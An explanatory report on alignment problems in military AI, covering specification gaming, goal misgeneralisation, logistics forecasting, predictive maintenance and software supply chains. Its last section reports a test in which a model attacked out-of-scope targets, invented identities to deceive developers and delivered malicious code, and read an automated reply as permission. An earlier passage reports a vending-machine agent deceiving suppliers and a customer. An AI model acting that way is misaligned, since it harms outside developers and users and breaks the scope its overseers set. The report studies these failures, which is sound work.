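# Alignment problems in military AI: supply chains and combat

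## What alignment means for a military system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned when it pursues what the people responsible for it intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned, however skilfully it does so. Armed forces face this problem in supply work, where software forecasts demand for spare parts and schedules repairs, and in combat, where software helps to find, choose and strike targets. Many of these systems are decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend actions to human decision-makers but do not fire weapons themselves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems fall outside the US defence department's main policy on autonomous weapons.

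The word "alignment" has more than one meaning in defence circles. The lexicon of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office defines it, for generative AI only, as "a measure of whether artificial intelligence models represent human preferences or values" in what they do and produce. *Off Target* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines it more narrowly as ensuring that AI systems pursue intended objectives. CNAS also notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 uses the word without defining it.

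A system can be aligned under one definition and misaligned under the other. A chatbot that refuses to help plan a lawful strike may represent the values of many people, but it has not done what the officer who asked intended. A supply program that follows orders to send the last fuel to a tank brigade, leaving a field hospital without power, has met the intended objective but violated most people's values. The Pentagon office's definition also doesn't specify whose values count. The CNAS definition is easier for an investigator to apply, since orders and design documents record at least part of what people intended. However, it allows a system to count as perfectly aligned when it carries out an unlawful order.

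*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) defines alignment as consistency with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set. Browne serves in the US Air Force and Bailey works at the National Intelligence University. Their example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. An aligned one respects no-strike zones and ceasefires and does not search for targets outside its authorisation.

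### From political aim to learned behaviour

Armies have long experience of getting subordinates to do what superiors want. Their main tool is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when their orders do not cover the situation. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back to the Prussian army. It quotes Australian doctrine, under which mission command (telling people what to achieve and leaving the method to them) is impossible without a stated intent. The paper also examines whether a machine could meet the principles of mission command. For a number of these principles, its answer is "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role and the people around it.

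Suppose a government wants to keep a road open to a besieged town without drawing a neighbouring country into the war. The general's stated intent is that convoys should get through until peace talks end. It may not mention the neighbour, because everyone on the staff already knows about it. The rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom soldiers may use force, forbid fire across the border river and cover the situations their drafters foresaw. A software contractor needs something a computer can count, so it trains a program to flag rocket launchers in drone video and scores it by the number of flags that analysts confirm. That number is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the thing its users want. It does not measure whether convoys get through, whether the talks continue or whether the neighbour stays out of the war. The program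 then learns from its examples some way to score well, which may or may not be spotting launchers.

In the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025), the army lawyer Benjamin Zeskind explains why the middle of this chain is so hard to write as code. People convey intent in phone calls, emails and meetings. It may change every day, and a single statement in a call can amount to a new tactical directive. The law of war adds terms that are hard to quantify. Proportionality, for instance, forbids attacks in which the expected incidental harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Of two otherwise identical strikes, one can be proportionate and the other not because of facts that nobody can readily observe on the battlefield. Zeskind is writing about weapons that act alone. A program that only recommends targets leaves the legal judgement to a person,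 at least formally, but somebody still had to choose what it would score.

Some of this loss occurs even when nobody makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function, the rule that scores a learning system, to a contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 looks complete, but neither party intends it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. Contract drafters leave such gaps because they cannot think of everything, because thinking takes effort, and because some conditions are impossible to state or verify. Designers of AI systems leave gaps for much the same reasons, and the paper calls the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

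Incomplete human contracts still work because courts, custom and law supply the terms that nobody wrote down. Doctrine and shared training do the same for a lieutenant with incomplete orders. Language models have absorbed a good deal of this background from human text since 2018, which probably makes the comparison with human contracts less bleak for systems built on them, but a program trained only on drone video has none of it.

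### The robot arm and the coin

Two laboratory experiments show how the last steps of the chain fail. One, the robot arm, comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes joint work with DeepMind on training machines without a hand-written goal. The arm is a case of specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples when they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020).

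In this method, a simulated robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two short video clips of it and picked the one closer to the task. A program worked out the reward function that best explained the person's choices, and the robot trained to maximise that reward by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for a score. The process then repeated, with the person comparing more clips where the program was least certain. In one task, the robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. It had learned to get approval from a person who could see the scene through only one camera. OpenAI fixed this fault by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the judges estimate depth.

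Humans supervised the robot throughout, and it learned to exploit their judgement. A military program scored by analysts' confirmations could do the same. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate shortcut that a weaker one would miss, so exact specification matters more as algorithms improve.

Even when the scoring is correct, a system can learn a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended goal in new ones. This is called goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, they always put the coin at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When they moved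 the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, and both goals fit every training level.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent in new conditions still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the one its designers intended, and so scores low on the intended one. If the agent dies or gets stuck instead, its capabilities have failed. Their formal test is whether the agent's path is more probable for something optimising a reward than for a device running a fixed routine. They computed this explicitly only in a small grid world, so an investigator of any fielded system has to judge from behaviour and design records.

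A test score alone can hide the difference. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a player that chose randomly among rightward moves got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time by running into it, and the trained agent did only 3.63 per cent better. Someone who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the agent had learned to collect the coin, but not very well, and needed more training.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But the experimenters knew which two goals the training had to distinguish, while a defence contractor has to guess which patterns on the training range will not hold abroad.

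### Six kinds of failure

Many harmful outputs have nothing to do with misalignment and need different repairs. The launcher-spotting program on the besieged road, for example, could have six separate faults.

| Kind of failure | What is wrong | Imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The system competently pursues something its users did not intend | The program learns that tightly cropped pictures win more confirmations, because analysts cannot see the farmyard around the vehicle |
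| Malfunction | A part breaks, or code runs wrongly | A clock fault shifts every map reference by 300 metres |
| Lack of skill | The system has the right aim and cannot achieve it | In fog the program takes logging trucks for launchers |
| Bad data | The system works as designed on false or stale information | A site list still shows a depot that the enemy left two years ago and a grain merchant now uses |
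| Misuse | A person turns the system to a forbidden purpose | An officer enters a journalist's car as a launcher in order to track it |
| Enemy tampering | An adversary alters the inputs, the training or the code | Enemy crews tape patterns to their launchers so that the program reads them as buses |

The taped launcher is what the Chief Digital and AI Office calls an adversarial example, an input that someone has purposely altered so that a working model misclassifies it. If the enemy had instead slipped doctored pictures into the training set, the office would call it data poisoning.

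These categories overlap. Browne and Bailey mention a vision system that was trained mostly on desert scenes and struggles in jungle, which could count as either bad data or lack of skill. CNAS observes that a model compromised by an enemy may behave much like a misaligned one. Asking what would fix a fault helps to classify it. Better training images would help with the fog, a corrected list would resolve the grain merchant's case, and a patch would fix the clock. None of these would stop the cropping, because the program would still be scored on confirmations.

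*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment more narrowly. It divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms from the interaction of many people and systems, which no single one of them could have prevented by behaving differently). Misalignment requires that the system "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent, though the paper uses the word broadly enough to cover an "instinctive" bias picked up in training. The paper is concerned with highly capable future systems, and its knowledge test would be hard to apply to a missile battery's software or a ranking algorithm. The coin agent had no notion of what its designers wanted, so whether it met the test would depend on how broadly one read "knowingly".

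With decision-support systems, a person decides whether to act on the output before a strike and could in principle catch any of the six faults. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can keep them from doing so, though it doesn't explain how the faults arose. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias and very short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Browne and Bailey also describe the opposite error, in which operators reject sound advice because they distrust its source.

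### Misalignment and unreliability

CNAS contrasts misalignment with ordinary unreliability on three counts, and the evidence for them is uneven. The best supported concerns capability. Improving a system that merely lacks skill makes it safer, while improving one that has learned to target the wrong things may only make it better at finding them. Langosco and colleagues argue similarly that an agent capably pursuing a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one risks only accidents. (With live missiles, "only" is doing a lot of work.)

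CNAS also warns that tests can miss the fault, because a system with the wrong objective may appear to behave correctly as long as the test resembles its training. The coin agent shows this clearly. Language models that recognise when they are being tested make the problem worse.

Finally, CNAS argues that errors from misalignment tend to compound. An unreliable system may correct its own mistakes, but a misaligned one keeps moving in the wrong direction and may resist correction. A misaligned logistics algorithm could keep optimising for the wrong thing until the whole force has a systematic weakness, whereas an imperfect one wastes some fuel.

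That is plausible, but Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that counts somewhat against it in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave several 2025 language models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each, and split the errors by the formula error = bias² + variance. Bias is the part that stays the same from run to run, as it would in a model steadily pursuing a wrong goal, and variance is the part that changes between runs. On science questions, coding and safety tests, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. They therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

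This does not refute CNAS, whose claim is about systems that are already misaligned, but it suggests that such systems may cause a smaller share of the problems on long tasks than the argument implies. Not all bias is misalignment, either, since a model that repeats one false fact 30 times is consistent but simply mistaken.

CNAS suspects that misalignment is more likely in war than elsewhere, though it concedes that there has been little research on this. Its most convincing reason is that war keeps producing conditions outside the training data. Zeskind makes the same complaint about data from past wars, since a fight in the South China Sea would not look like Ukraine and any dataset will almost always be out of date. An enemy also has a strong incentive to look for situations in which the learned goal and the intended one lead to different actions, as a researcher did in the game by moving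 the coin.

Another of CNAS's reasons applies mainly to language models. Commercial developers train these to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military work requires withholding information from people without clearance, deceiving adversaries and using force with discrimination. The model has to do these things when someone with authority permits them, without the behaviour spreading to other settings. Developers have begun to write explicit hierarchies of who may authorise what. A program that classifies vehicles doesn't have this problem, because it was never trained to be harmless.

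A sceptic could argue that alignment is just another name for reliability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the Pentagon's five principles for AI as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The list does not include "aligned", and a weapon that consistently hits the wrong thing is unreliable in any ordinary sense. Armed forces have invested in testing for decades, partly because of accidents such as the Patriot missile failures of 1991 and 2003.

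CNAS calls alignment a "separate but related" problem and says agencies should treat it as distinct when they buy, test and field AI. It argues that the old methods worked reasonably well for conventional software because engineers could trace its explicit rules. A neural network has no such rules because it learns its behaviour from data.

The distinction between alignment and reliability seems worth keeping as a guide to testing, even though the sceptic is right that a broad enough notion of reliability would cover everything CNAS describes. The coin agent was highly reliable on its training levels, and more trials on those levels would only have raised confidence in it. Browne and Bailey therefore make alignment and "justified confidence", meaning evidence of reliable performance, separate gates that a system must pass before deployment. They admit that alignment is hard to measure and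 that what counts as "aligned enough" is partly a normative judgement, so a commander who adopts the alignment gate still has to decide what a system must do to pass it.

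## AI in military logistics

An armed force has to buy most of its spare parts before anyone asks for them. Planners estimate what will wear out, decide how many of each part to keep and where, find manufacturers, and get the parts to the right airfield or ship. For decades, they have used fixed formulas for much of the arithmetic. Machine learning systems, which find patterns in past records, are now taking over some of it. These systems can forecast demand and delivery dates, recommend stock levels, warn that a component is about to fail, plan shipping routes, and find suppliers or flag those likely to be unreliable.

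In the United States, the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) buys and stores most of the consumable items that the forces use, and it has begun to supplement its forecasting formulas with machine learning. The Air Force predicts equipment failures with a tool called PANDA. Work on suppliers seems to be at an earlier stage. The Pentagon is developing an AI tool that looks for firms able to make scarce parts, according to Luckenbaugh (2026), in *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*. The trade news site ExecutiveGov describes a DLA proposal, VALOR, that would flag supplier risks early. (Attacks on software suppliers are a separate problem, as is the formal "supply-chain risk" label at issue between the Pentagon and Anthropic.)

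### Forecasting for five million items

Bella (2026), a planner at the US Defense Logistics Agency, reports in *Transforming defense logistics planning* that four-fifths of the agency's five million items average no orders in a year, and that 70 per cent of the items it stocks take more than six months to arrive from the maker. Each of the agency's existing planning methods extrapolates from a single variable, such as past orders. The methods leave about 60 per cent of items adequately planned, 20 per cent overstocked and 20 per cent short. A forecast that simply repeated past demand would be 50 per cent accurate, three percentage points better than the one the agency publishes.

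The DLA's first machine-learning project to change actual decisions predicted delivery times. The team analysed ten years of purchases with a random forest, a model that combines the output of many decision trees. The team estimates that the model will cut the error in predicted delivery times by 32 days. In March 2025 planners changed 165,000 delivery times on the model's advice, making exceptions where colleagues were not persuaded, after what Bella describes as countless late-night phone calls. A neural network for forecasting demand, which the DLA revived in July 2025 from a 2019 trial, has so far improved forecasts only in simulation. For a sample of 50,000 items, accuracy rose by 3.5 per cent and over-forecasting fell by $102 million.

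Bella writes that the DLA exists to maximise the readiness of the forces, unlike a company that maximises revenue. But a forecasting program needs a number to aim at, and readiness is hard to express as one. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023), the work of the US Department of Defense's internal watchdog, sets out the measure that the DLA applies to forecasts it receives from the Army:

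accuracy = 1 − |forecast − orders| ÷ (the larger of the two)

The Army scores 25 per cent for accuracy if it forecasts four of an item and orders one, or if it forecasts one and orders four. The first error leaves three surplus parts, while the second may ground three helicopters. The formula also gives a seat cushion and a rotor part the same weight, so a program trained only to raise the score would gain no more from forecasting the rotor part correctly than from forecasting the cushion correctly.

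By this measure the Army's forecasts averaged 20 per cent in fiscal year 2021. The Army overstated its needs for some parts by $202 million and ordered $148 million of others that it had not forecast. Bella proposes planning instead by weapon system, or by whatever most limits readiness. In theory the DLA's neural network allows this, because planners can give more weight to chosen characteristics of an item. He adds that the agency must first update its list of mission-critical parts, since the models would depend on it.

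### A planner with $195,000

An invented example shows how much the choice of target can matter. Suppose an air force gives a planner $195,000 and scores the planner on the share of requests met from stock. Units will make 950 requests for a $100 convenience part and 50 requests, each for a different aircraft, for a $10,000 part that the aircraft cannot fly without. A dollar spent on the cheaper part meets 100 times as many requests, so the planner scores highest by buying all 950 cheaper parts for $95,000 and spending the remaining $100,000 on ten of the others.

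| Plan | $100 parts | $10,000 parts | Requests met | Aircraft grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the score | 950 | 10 | 96% | 40 |
| Best for the aircraft | 50 | 19 | 6.9% | 31 |

The planner has done what the score rewards, and 40 aircraft cannot fly. If a program had drawn up the plan, this would be a plain case of misalignment. But the metric accounts for only nine of the 40, fewer than the 96 per cent suggests. The budget covers just 19 of the expensive parts, so the other 31 aircraft would stay on the ground under any plan.

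The obvious fix is to give the expensive part more weight, but it is easy to set the weight too low. If each one counted as ten requests, the plan would not change, because the cheap part would still yield ten times as many points per dollar. The planner switches to the expensive part only when the weight exceeds 100.

People game performance measures even without software. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Air Force repair depots often changed their target dates to match the actual dates after finishing the work, so no delay appeared (Sandboxx, *Air Force underestimates aircraft maintenance delays, government watchdog finds*). A program trained on those records to predict late repairs would underestimate how often they occur.

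Even readiness can be the wrong target if it becomes an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has a theorem about this problem. In its central example, an agent can wait at an intermediate point that is useful only as a route to a final goal worth M. Once it leaves for the goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the score gives as little as M/20 for time at the intermediate point, the agent gets the highest average score by staying there permanently. Similarly, a scheduling program rewarded only for the share of aircraft ready to fly could raise its score by flying them less.

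### The things an objective leaves out

The planner's score omitted one thing that mattered. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines incomplete objectives in general. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and can change the world only through a robot, whose score depends on only J of those attributes, where J is smaller than L. The person's utility U and a function C both rise with every attribute, and the robot can reach only states in which C is zero or less. This limit represents shared resources, since beyond some point more of one attribute requires less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot raises its score step by step towards the highest attainable level, and nobody changes how the score is calculated or switches the robot off.

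Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the score includes. The score would rise, so the process could not have settled.

That may be harmless, since the omitted things may not matter much. A second theorem gives the conditions under which it does harm. Loosely, pushing too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen with diminishing returns. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimisation will eventually push the person below it if at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This holds for any incomplete score and any optimisation method.

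The paper illustrates the result with a website's recommendations, where utility is the sum of four attributes and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The same arithmetic applies to an invented logistics example in which the attributes are requests met, money saved, surge capacity (the ability to produce much more in an emergency) and second suppliers, and the program's score counts only the first two. Suppose those two start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, for a total utility of 17.6. As the program shifts resources towards the attributes it scores, utility at first rises, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5. The score is then 10 and can still rise, so the program continues until the first two attributes reach about 7.1 and the others fall to zero. By then the score has risen steadily from 4 to 14.1, while utility has fallen to 14.1, below where it began.

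The wartime value of spare stock is easy to leave out of an optimisation. Bella mentions a technique that optimises stock across all levels of a supply chain at once and has cut inventory by as much as 35 per cent in some businesses while keeping service high. A cut of that size would free almost $6 billion for the DLA. Some of that stock is surely waste. But peacetime service levels barely reflect the value of a part that nobody will need until a war starts, and the order history cannot show which parts those are. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Naval Supply Systems Command Management of Inventory Items* (2026) examined how the Navy manages items with no demand for five years or more. These items present the same difficulty, since they may be obsolete or may be worth keeping for an emergency.

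Surge capacity is even easier to lose, because an idle production line costs money every month and fills no requests. Second suppliers are also easy to cut when compared on price. The F-35 fighter illustrates what can happen without them. Its suppliers have struggled to find alternative sources for canopies and other key parts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, and a shortage of spares has contributed to falling readiness. Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) puts the extra cost of the recovery plan at $13.7 billion through fiscal 2031. Neither article attributes these problems to an algorithm, but an algorithm that scored suppliers on price alone would push supply chains toward the same shortages, probably faster.

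Optimisation can still be worth using despite the theorem. Real losses have a limit because a warehouse cannot hold fewer than zero spares, though having none may still be serious. A program can also do some good overall before it does harm, as in the first half of the example, when the total rose even though surge capacity and second suppliers were already shrinking. The DLA's planners also intervene, as the exceptions to the delivery-time model show. The result is best read as a warning about programs that optimise a fixed score for a long time while nobody checks what the score leaves out.

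Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to forbid the robot to change attributes that the score omits, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. For example, a buyer could require at least two suppliers for every critical part before letting a program minimise cost. This works only for omissions that someone has thought of. The second is to revise the score regularly so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and acts slowly enough for people to keep up.

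### Forecasts that feed on one another's orders

Programs with reasonable objectives can do damage together when each forecasts demand from another's orders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a base uses 100 bearings a week and buys them from a depot, which buys from a wholesaler, which buys from a factory. Each aims to hold four weeks of stock, based on the latest week's demand, so each orders the latest demand plus four times any change in it.

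One week the base uses 110 bearings instead of the usual 100. It orders 110 + (4 × 10) = 150. The depot's demand has risen by 50, so it orders 150 + (4 × 50) = 350. The wholesaler's demand has risen by 250, so it orders 350 + (4 × 250) = 1,350. The factory receives an order more than 13 times the usual size because the base needed ten more bearings. If the base goes on using 110 a week, its next order is 110. The depot's demand has then fallen by 40, so by the same rule it has far too many bearings and orders nothing.

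During a real shortage, customers who expect rationing order more than they need to secure a share. A forecasting program that treats those orders as actual demand will predict an even larger shortage. Delivery delays inflate orders further, because customers forget what is already on its way and order it again.

Supply specialists call this amplification the bullwhip effect. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as stock managers, measures it as the ratio of demand variability between neighbouring levels of the chain. In the bearings example, the jump grows fivefold at each level. None of the participants is pursuing a wrong goal, and a better forecast of the next customer's orders would not help. The effect is closer to what Shah and colleagues call a structural risk than to misalignment.

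The usual remedy for the bullwhip effect is to let suppliers see what the final customer uses. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) sits at the far end of the military supply chain and, in Bella's words, "struggles mightily" with the effect. In his example, soldiers use a steady ten of an item each week, but the DLA receives one order for 130 every quarter. When the Army shared its internal consumption data for Bradley fighting vehicles, forecasts for fast-moving items became 8 per cent more accurate in trial simulations, but almost 80 per cent of items showed no improvement. This is roughly consistent with Croson and Donohue's experiments with human players, described in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), in which sharing stock information eased the effect without eliminating it.

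### Language models as stock managers

Those players were playing the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from MIT in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much to order. They cannot talk to one another, only the retailer sees customer demand, and shipments typically take two weeks. The players share the goal of keeping the chain's total cost low, and they pay for both surplus stock and unfilled orders. *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (2022) notes that with human players, large swings in stock usually appear within a few rounds.

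In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players in a civilian supply-chain simulation with language-model agents. They compared the agents with teams of students, just over 100 in total, from 12 Georgia Tech classes. In the best configuration, the agents' costs were up to 80 per cent lower than the student teams', averaged over 30 games. That configuration used a small model, Qwen-3 4B, with improved instructions, shared data and limits on what the agents could order.

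The agents' performance was less stable than the averages suggest. When the agents shared no information, many older models ran up costs about ten times as high as the human teams', and their total costs varied by between 13 and 46 per cent of the mean across identical games. Two models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules more than a quarter of the time. Newer models did much better, and moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 per cent. But the agents still sometimes placed very different orders in the same situation, and the differences grew up the supply chain and over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". It occurred even when customer demand was held fixed, so the variation came from the agents.

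Most of this looks like a lack of skill. The errors change from run to run, so in Hägele and colleagues' terms they are variance rather than bias. Asking a model several times and combining the answers did not eliminate them. Further training that rewarded low cost across the whole supply chain helped most. A fixed budget for each agent also worked well, because it stopped panic buying after a stock ran out. An army would have to use such budgets carefully, since war sometimes requires a sudden, enormous order.

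In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described deception in another civilian simulation, in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending-machine business. To get lower prices, the model promised suppliers exclusive business while buying from their competitors. It also promised a customer a refund that it did not pay. Andon Labs had instructed it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The episode is a fairly clear case of specification gaming, because the company presumably did not want fraud but set a goal that fraud could advance. Such deception would do more harm to a military buyer, which may depend on the same few suppliers for decades.

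### PANDA and the evidence on readiness

Predictive maintenance means trying to replace a part shortly before it would fail, rather than after it breaks or on a fixed schedule. The U.S. Air Force uses PANDA, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, to turn logistics data into maintenance alerts for this purpose, according to its *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM artificial intelligence toolkit* (CBM stands for condition-based maintenance). Edwards Air Force Base's *Rapid Sustainment Office’s Condition Based Maintenance Plus artificial intelligence toolkit* announced in May 2023 that the Air Force had made PANDA its official system of record for predictive maintenance.

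GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) gives examples that make a decent case for predictive maintenance. Sensors on an Army Apache helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and the responsible commander said the warning may have saved two lives. The Army credits such methods with preventing four serious aircraft accidents. The Marine Corps reported 32 per cent less downtime for its amphibious assault vehicles after 18 months. Episodes in which Navy aircrew lacked oxygen or lost cabin pressure rose from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017, and the Navy says a predictive approach introduced in 2019 cut them by about 80 per cent. The Air Force's examples are smaller. It avoided 84 hours of unscheduled work, worth $1.2 million, on eight C-5 cargo aircraft, and saved an estimated $5 million on ten B-1 bombers over two years.

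The services reported these figures from limited trials of predictive maintenance in general, which does not always involve AI. GAO found that only the Navy had measures designed to show whether the predictions worked, and Army officials conceded that they could not demonstrate cause and effect. By January 2026, according to GAO's tracking, the services had carried out nine of its 16 recommendations. The seven still open included those telling the Air Force to set measurable goals and monitor results. PANDA has been the official system for more than three years, but as of January GAO could not confirm that the Air Force had an agreed way to tell how well such tools work.

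The accuracy of predictive maintenance is hard to measure because when an alert leads a mechanic to remove a part, nobody finds out when, or whether, the part would have failed. In June 2022 the DoD Inspector General recommended a standard way to distinguish parts that mechanics remove because of a forecast. Without one, a model retrained on removal records could treat removals prompted by its own alerts as failures and recommend more of the same kind. The model would appear increasingly accurate while mechanics sent good parts to the workshop. This danger is hypothetical, but it follows fairly directly from the gap that the Inspector General found.

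A maintenance alert is also of little use if no replacement part is available. During GAO's visit, Air Force officials said they had no additional spares to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker. Replacing parts early raises demand for spares in the short term because units request the new part before they send back the old one for overhaul. A forecasting program further up the supply chain may treat this temporary increase as a lasting one.

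The Pentagon has started to link parts purchases to readiness more directly. Patrick Kelleher, its senior official for materiel readiness, told a panel in May 2026 about Monument, an AI tool that estimates how much buying particular parts would improve a weapon's readiness. That measure is much closer to the right target than the share of requests met. Better software won't supply the workers to fit those parts, though. Luckenbaugh reports that Kelleher also said the department lacks these workers and that there is "no short-term fix".

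### ALIS and the faults on record

The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) was the F-35's original system for tracking parts and managing maintenance. GAO visited five F-35 sites for a March 2020 report, and users at all five said the electronic records of parts were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. As a result, ALIS signalled that aircraft should stay on the ground when maintenance crews knew the parts were correctly installed and safe. Squadron leaders sometimes accepted the risk and decided to fly anyway.

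The false alerts from ALIS, the F-35's logistics system, came from faulty records. An aircraft without valid records for its critical parts probably should not fly, and ALIS enforced that rule, as the people responsible for the F-35 wanted. Correcting the records would therefore have stopped the false alerts, while changing the system's objective would not. Overriding the alerts is also dangerous, because crews who get used to dismissing false warnings may dismiss a true one.

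The inspector general's audit of the Army's forecasts describes a similar fault. One depot forecast a need for 415 shock absorber housings for Abrams tanks in 2021 and ordered 232. After the auditors asked, staff found that an error in a parts list had made the planning system multiply the forecast by nine, though they could not explain why. The same production order overstated needs by $7.4 million across 33 items, and the DLA bought $517,831 too much of one of them. The planning system multiplied the number of tanks due for repair by the share that usually needed each part, and used no machine learning. In another case, a depot forecast 283 rotor-blade sheaths and ordered 77, partly because Army managers had cut the repair programme. The Army accepted the audit's recommendations but objected that its findings did not allow enough for such changes.

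No public record appears to show a learned system disrupting a military supply chain through misalignment. CNAS's scenario of a logistics algorithm that slowly weakens a whole force remains hypothetical. One reason may be that there has been little opportunity, since the DLA first let a machine-learning model drive decisions in 2025. Another is that the records might not reveal such a failure. The DoD Inspector General could not reconstruct old forecasts because the Army's planning system kept no history of them, and staff did not track why forecasts went wrong. The auditors therefore could not identify the root causes of the errors they found. If a learned system had caused some of those errors, the missing records would have hidden its role.

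## AI agents and software supply chains

The developers of the program that forecasts spare parts write some of its code and take the rest from elsewhere, including free packages maintained by volunteers, tools from commercial vendors and, increasingly, a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. These components make up the program's software supply chain. Armed forces accept this dependence because writing everything themselves would cost far more and take far longer, and because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models. The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's signals-intelligence arm, was using Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 even though the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of incidents.

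Packages also depend on other packages. If a mission-planning program uses ten packages, each of those uses ten more, and each of those uses another ten, the program contains code from up to 1,110 packages, only ten of which the contractor chose. If 200 programs use the same package and update automatically, an attacker who corrupts it can corrupt all 200. The attacker doesn't have to break into each customer's network, because the customers' own machines download the change.

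Security staff have mostly worried about enemies and criminals attacking software supply chains. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a code runner, began attacking suppliers and other outside systems that nobody had told them to attack.

### The Astra test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models, often before their release. On 28 September 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, about a pre-release version of OpenAI's model. AISI gave Astra and two older OpenAI models a security test in a simulated environment with simulated internet targets. It switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

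GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs. The percentages could represent 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, a difference that would rarely arise by chance, but they could also represent 7 in 24 and 1 in 16, which would be much weaker evidence that the two models differ.

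Astra may have misread what it was allowed to do, but unclear wording cannot fully explain its behavior. Help Net Security reports that when AISI used stricter instructions limiting the test to named components on the local network, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets and completed the attack.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An officer who tells a subordinate to use their best judgement relies on a shared understanding of what lies outside the mission, and Astra either lacked that understanding or did not act on it.

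AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. Astra may have behaved differently after spotting signs that its surroundings were artificial. A model might attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, or behave better if it thinks it is being tested. AISI concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket, objects that OpenAI left the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although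 it included them in the system card (the technical report on the model).

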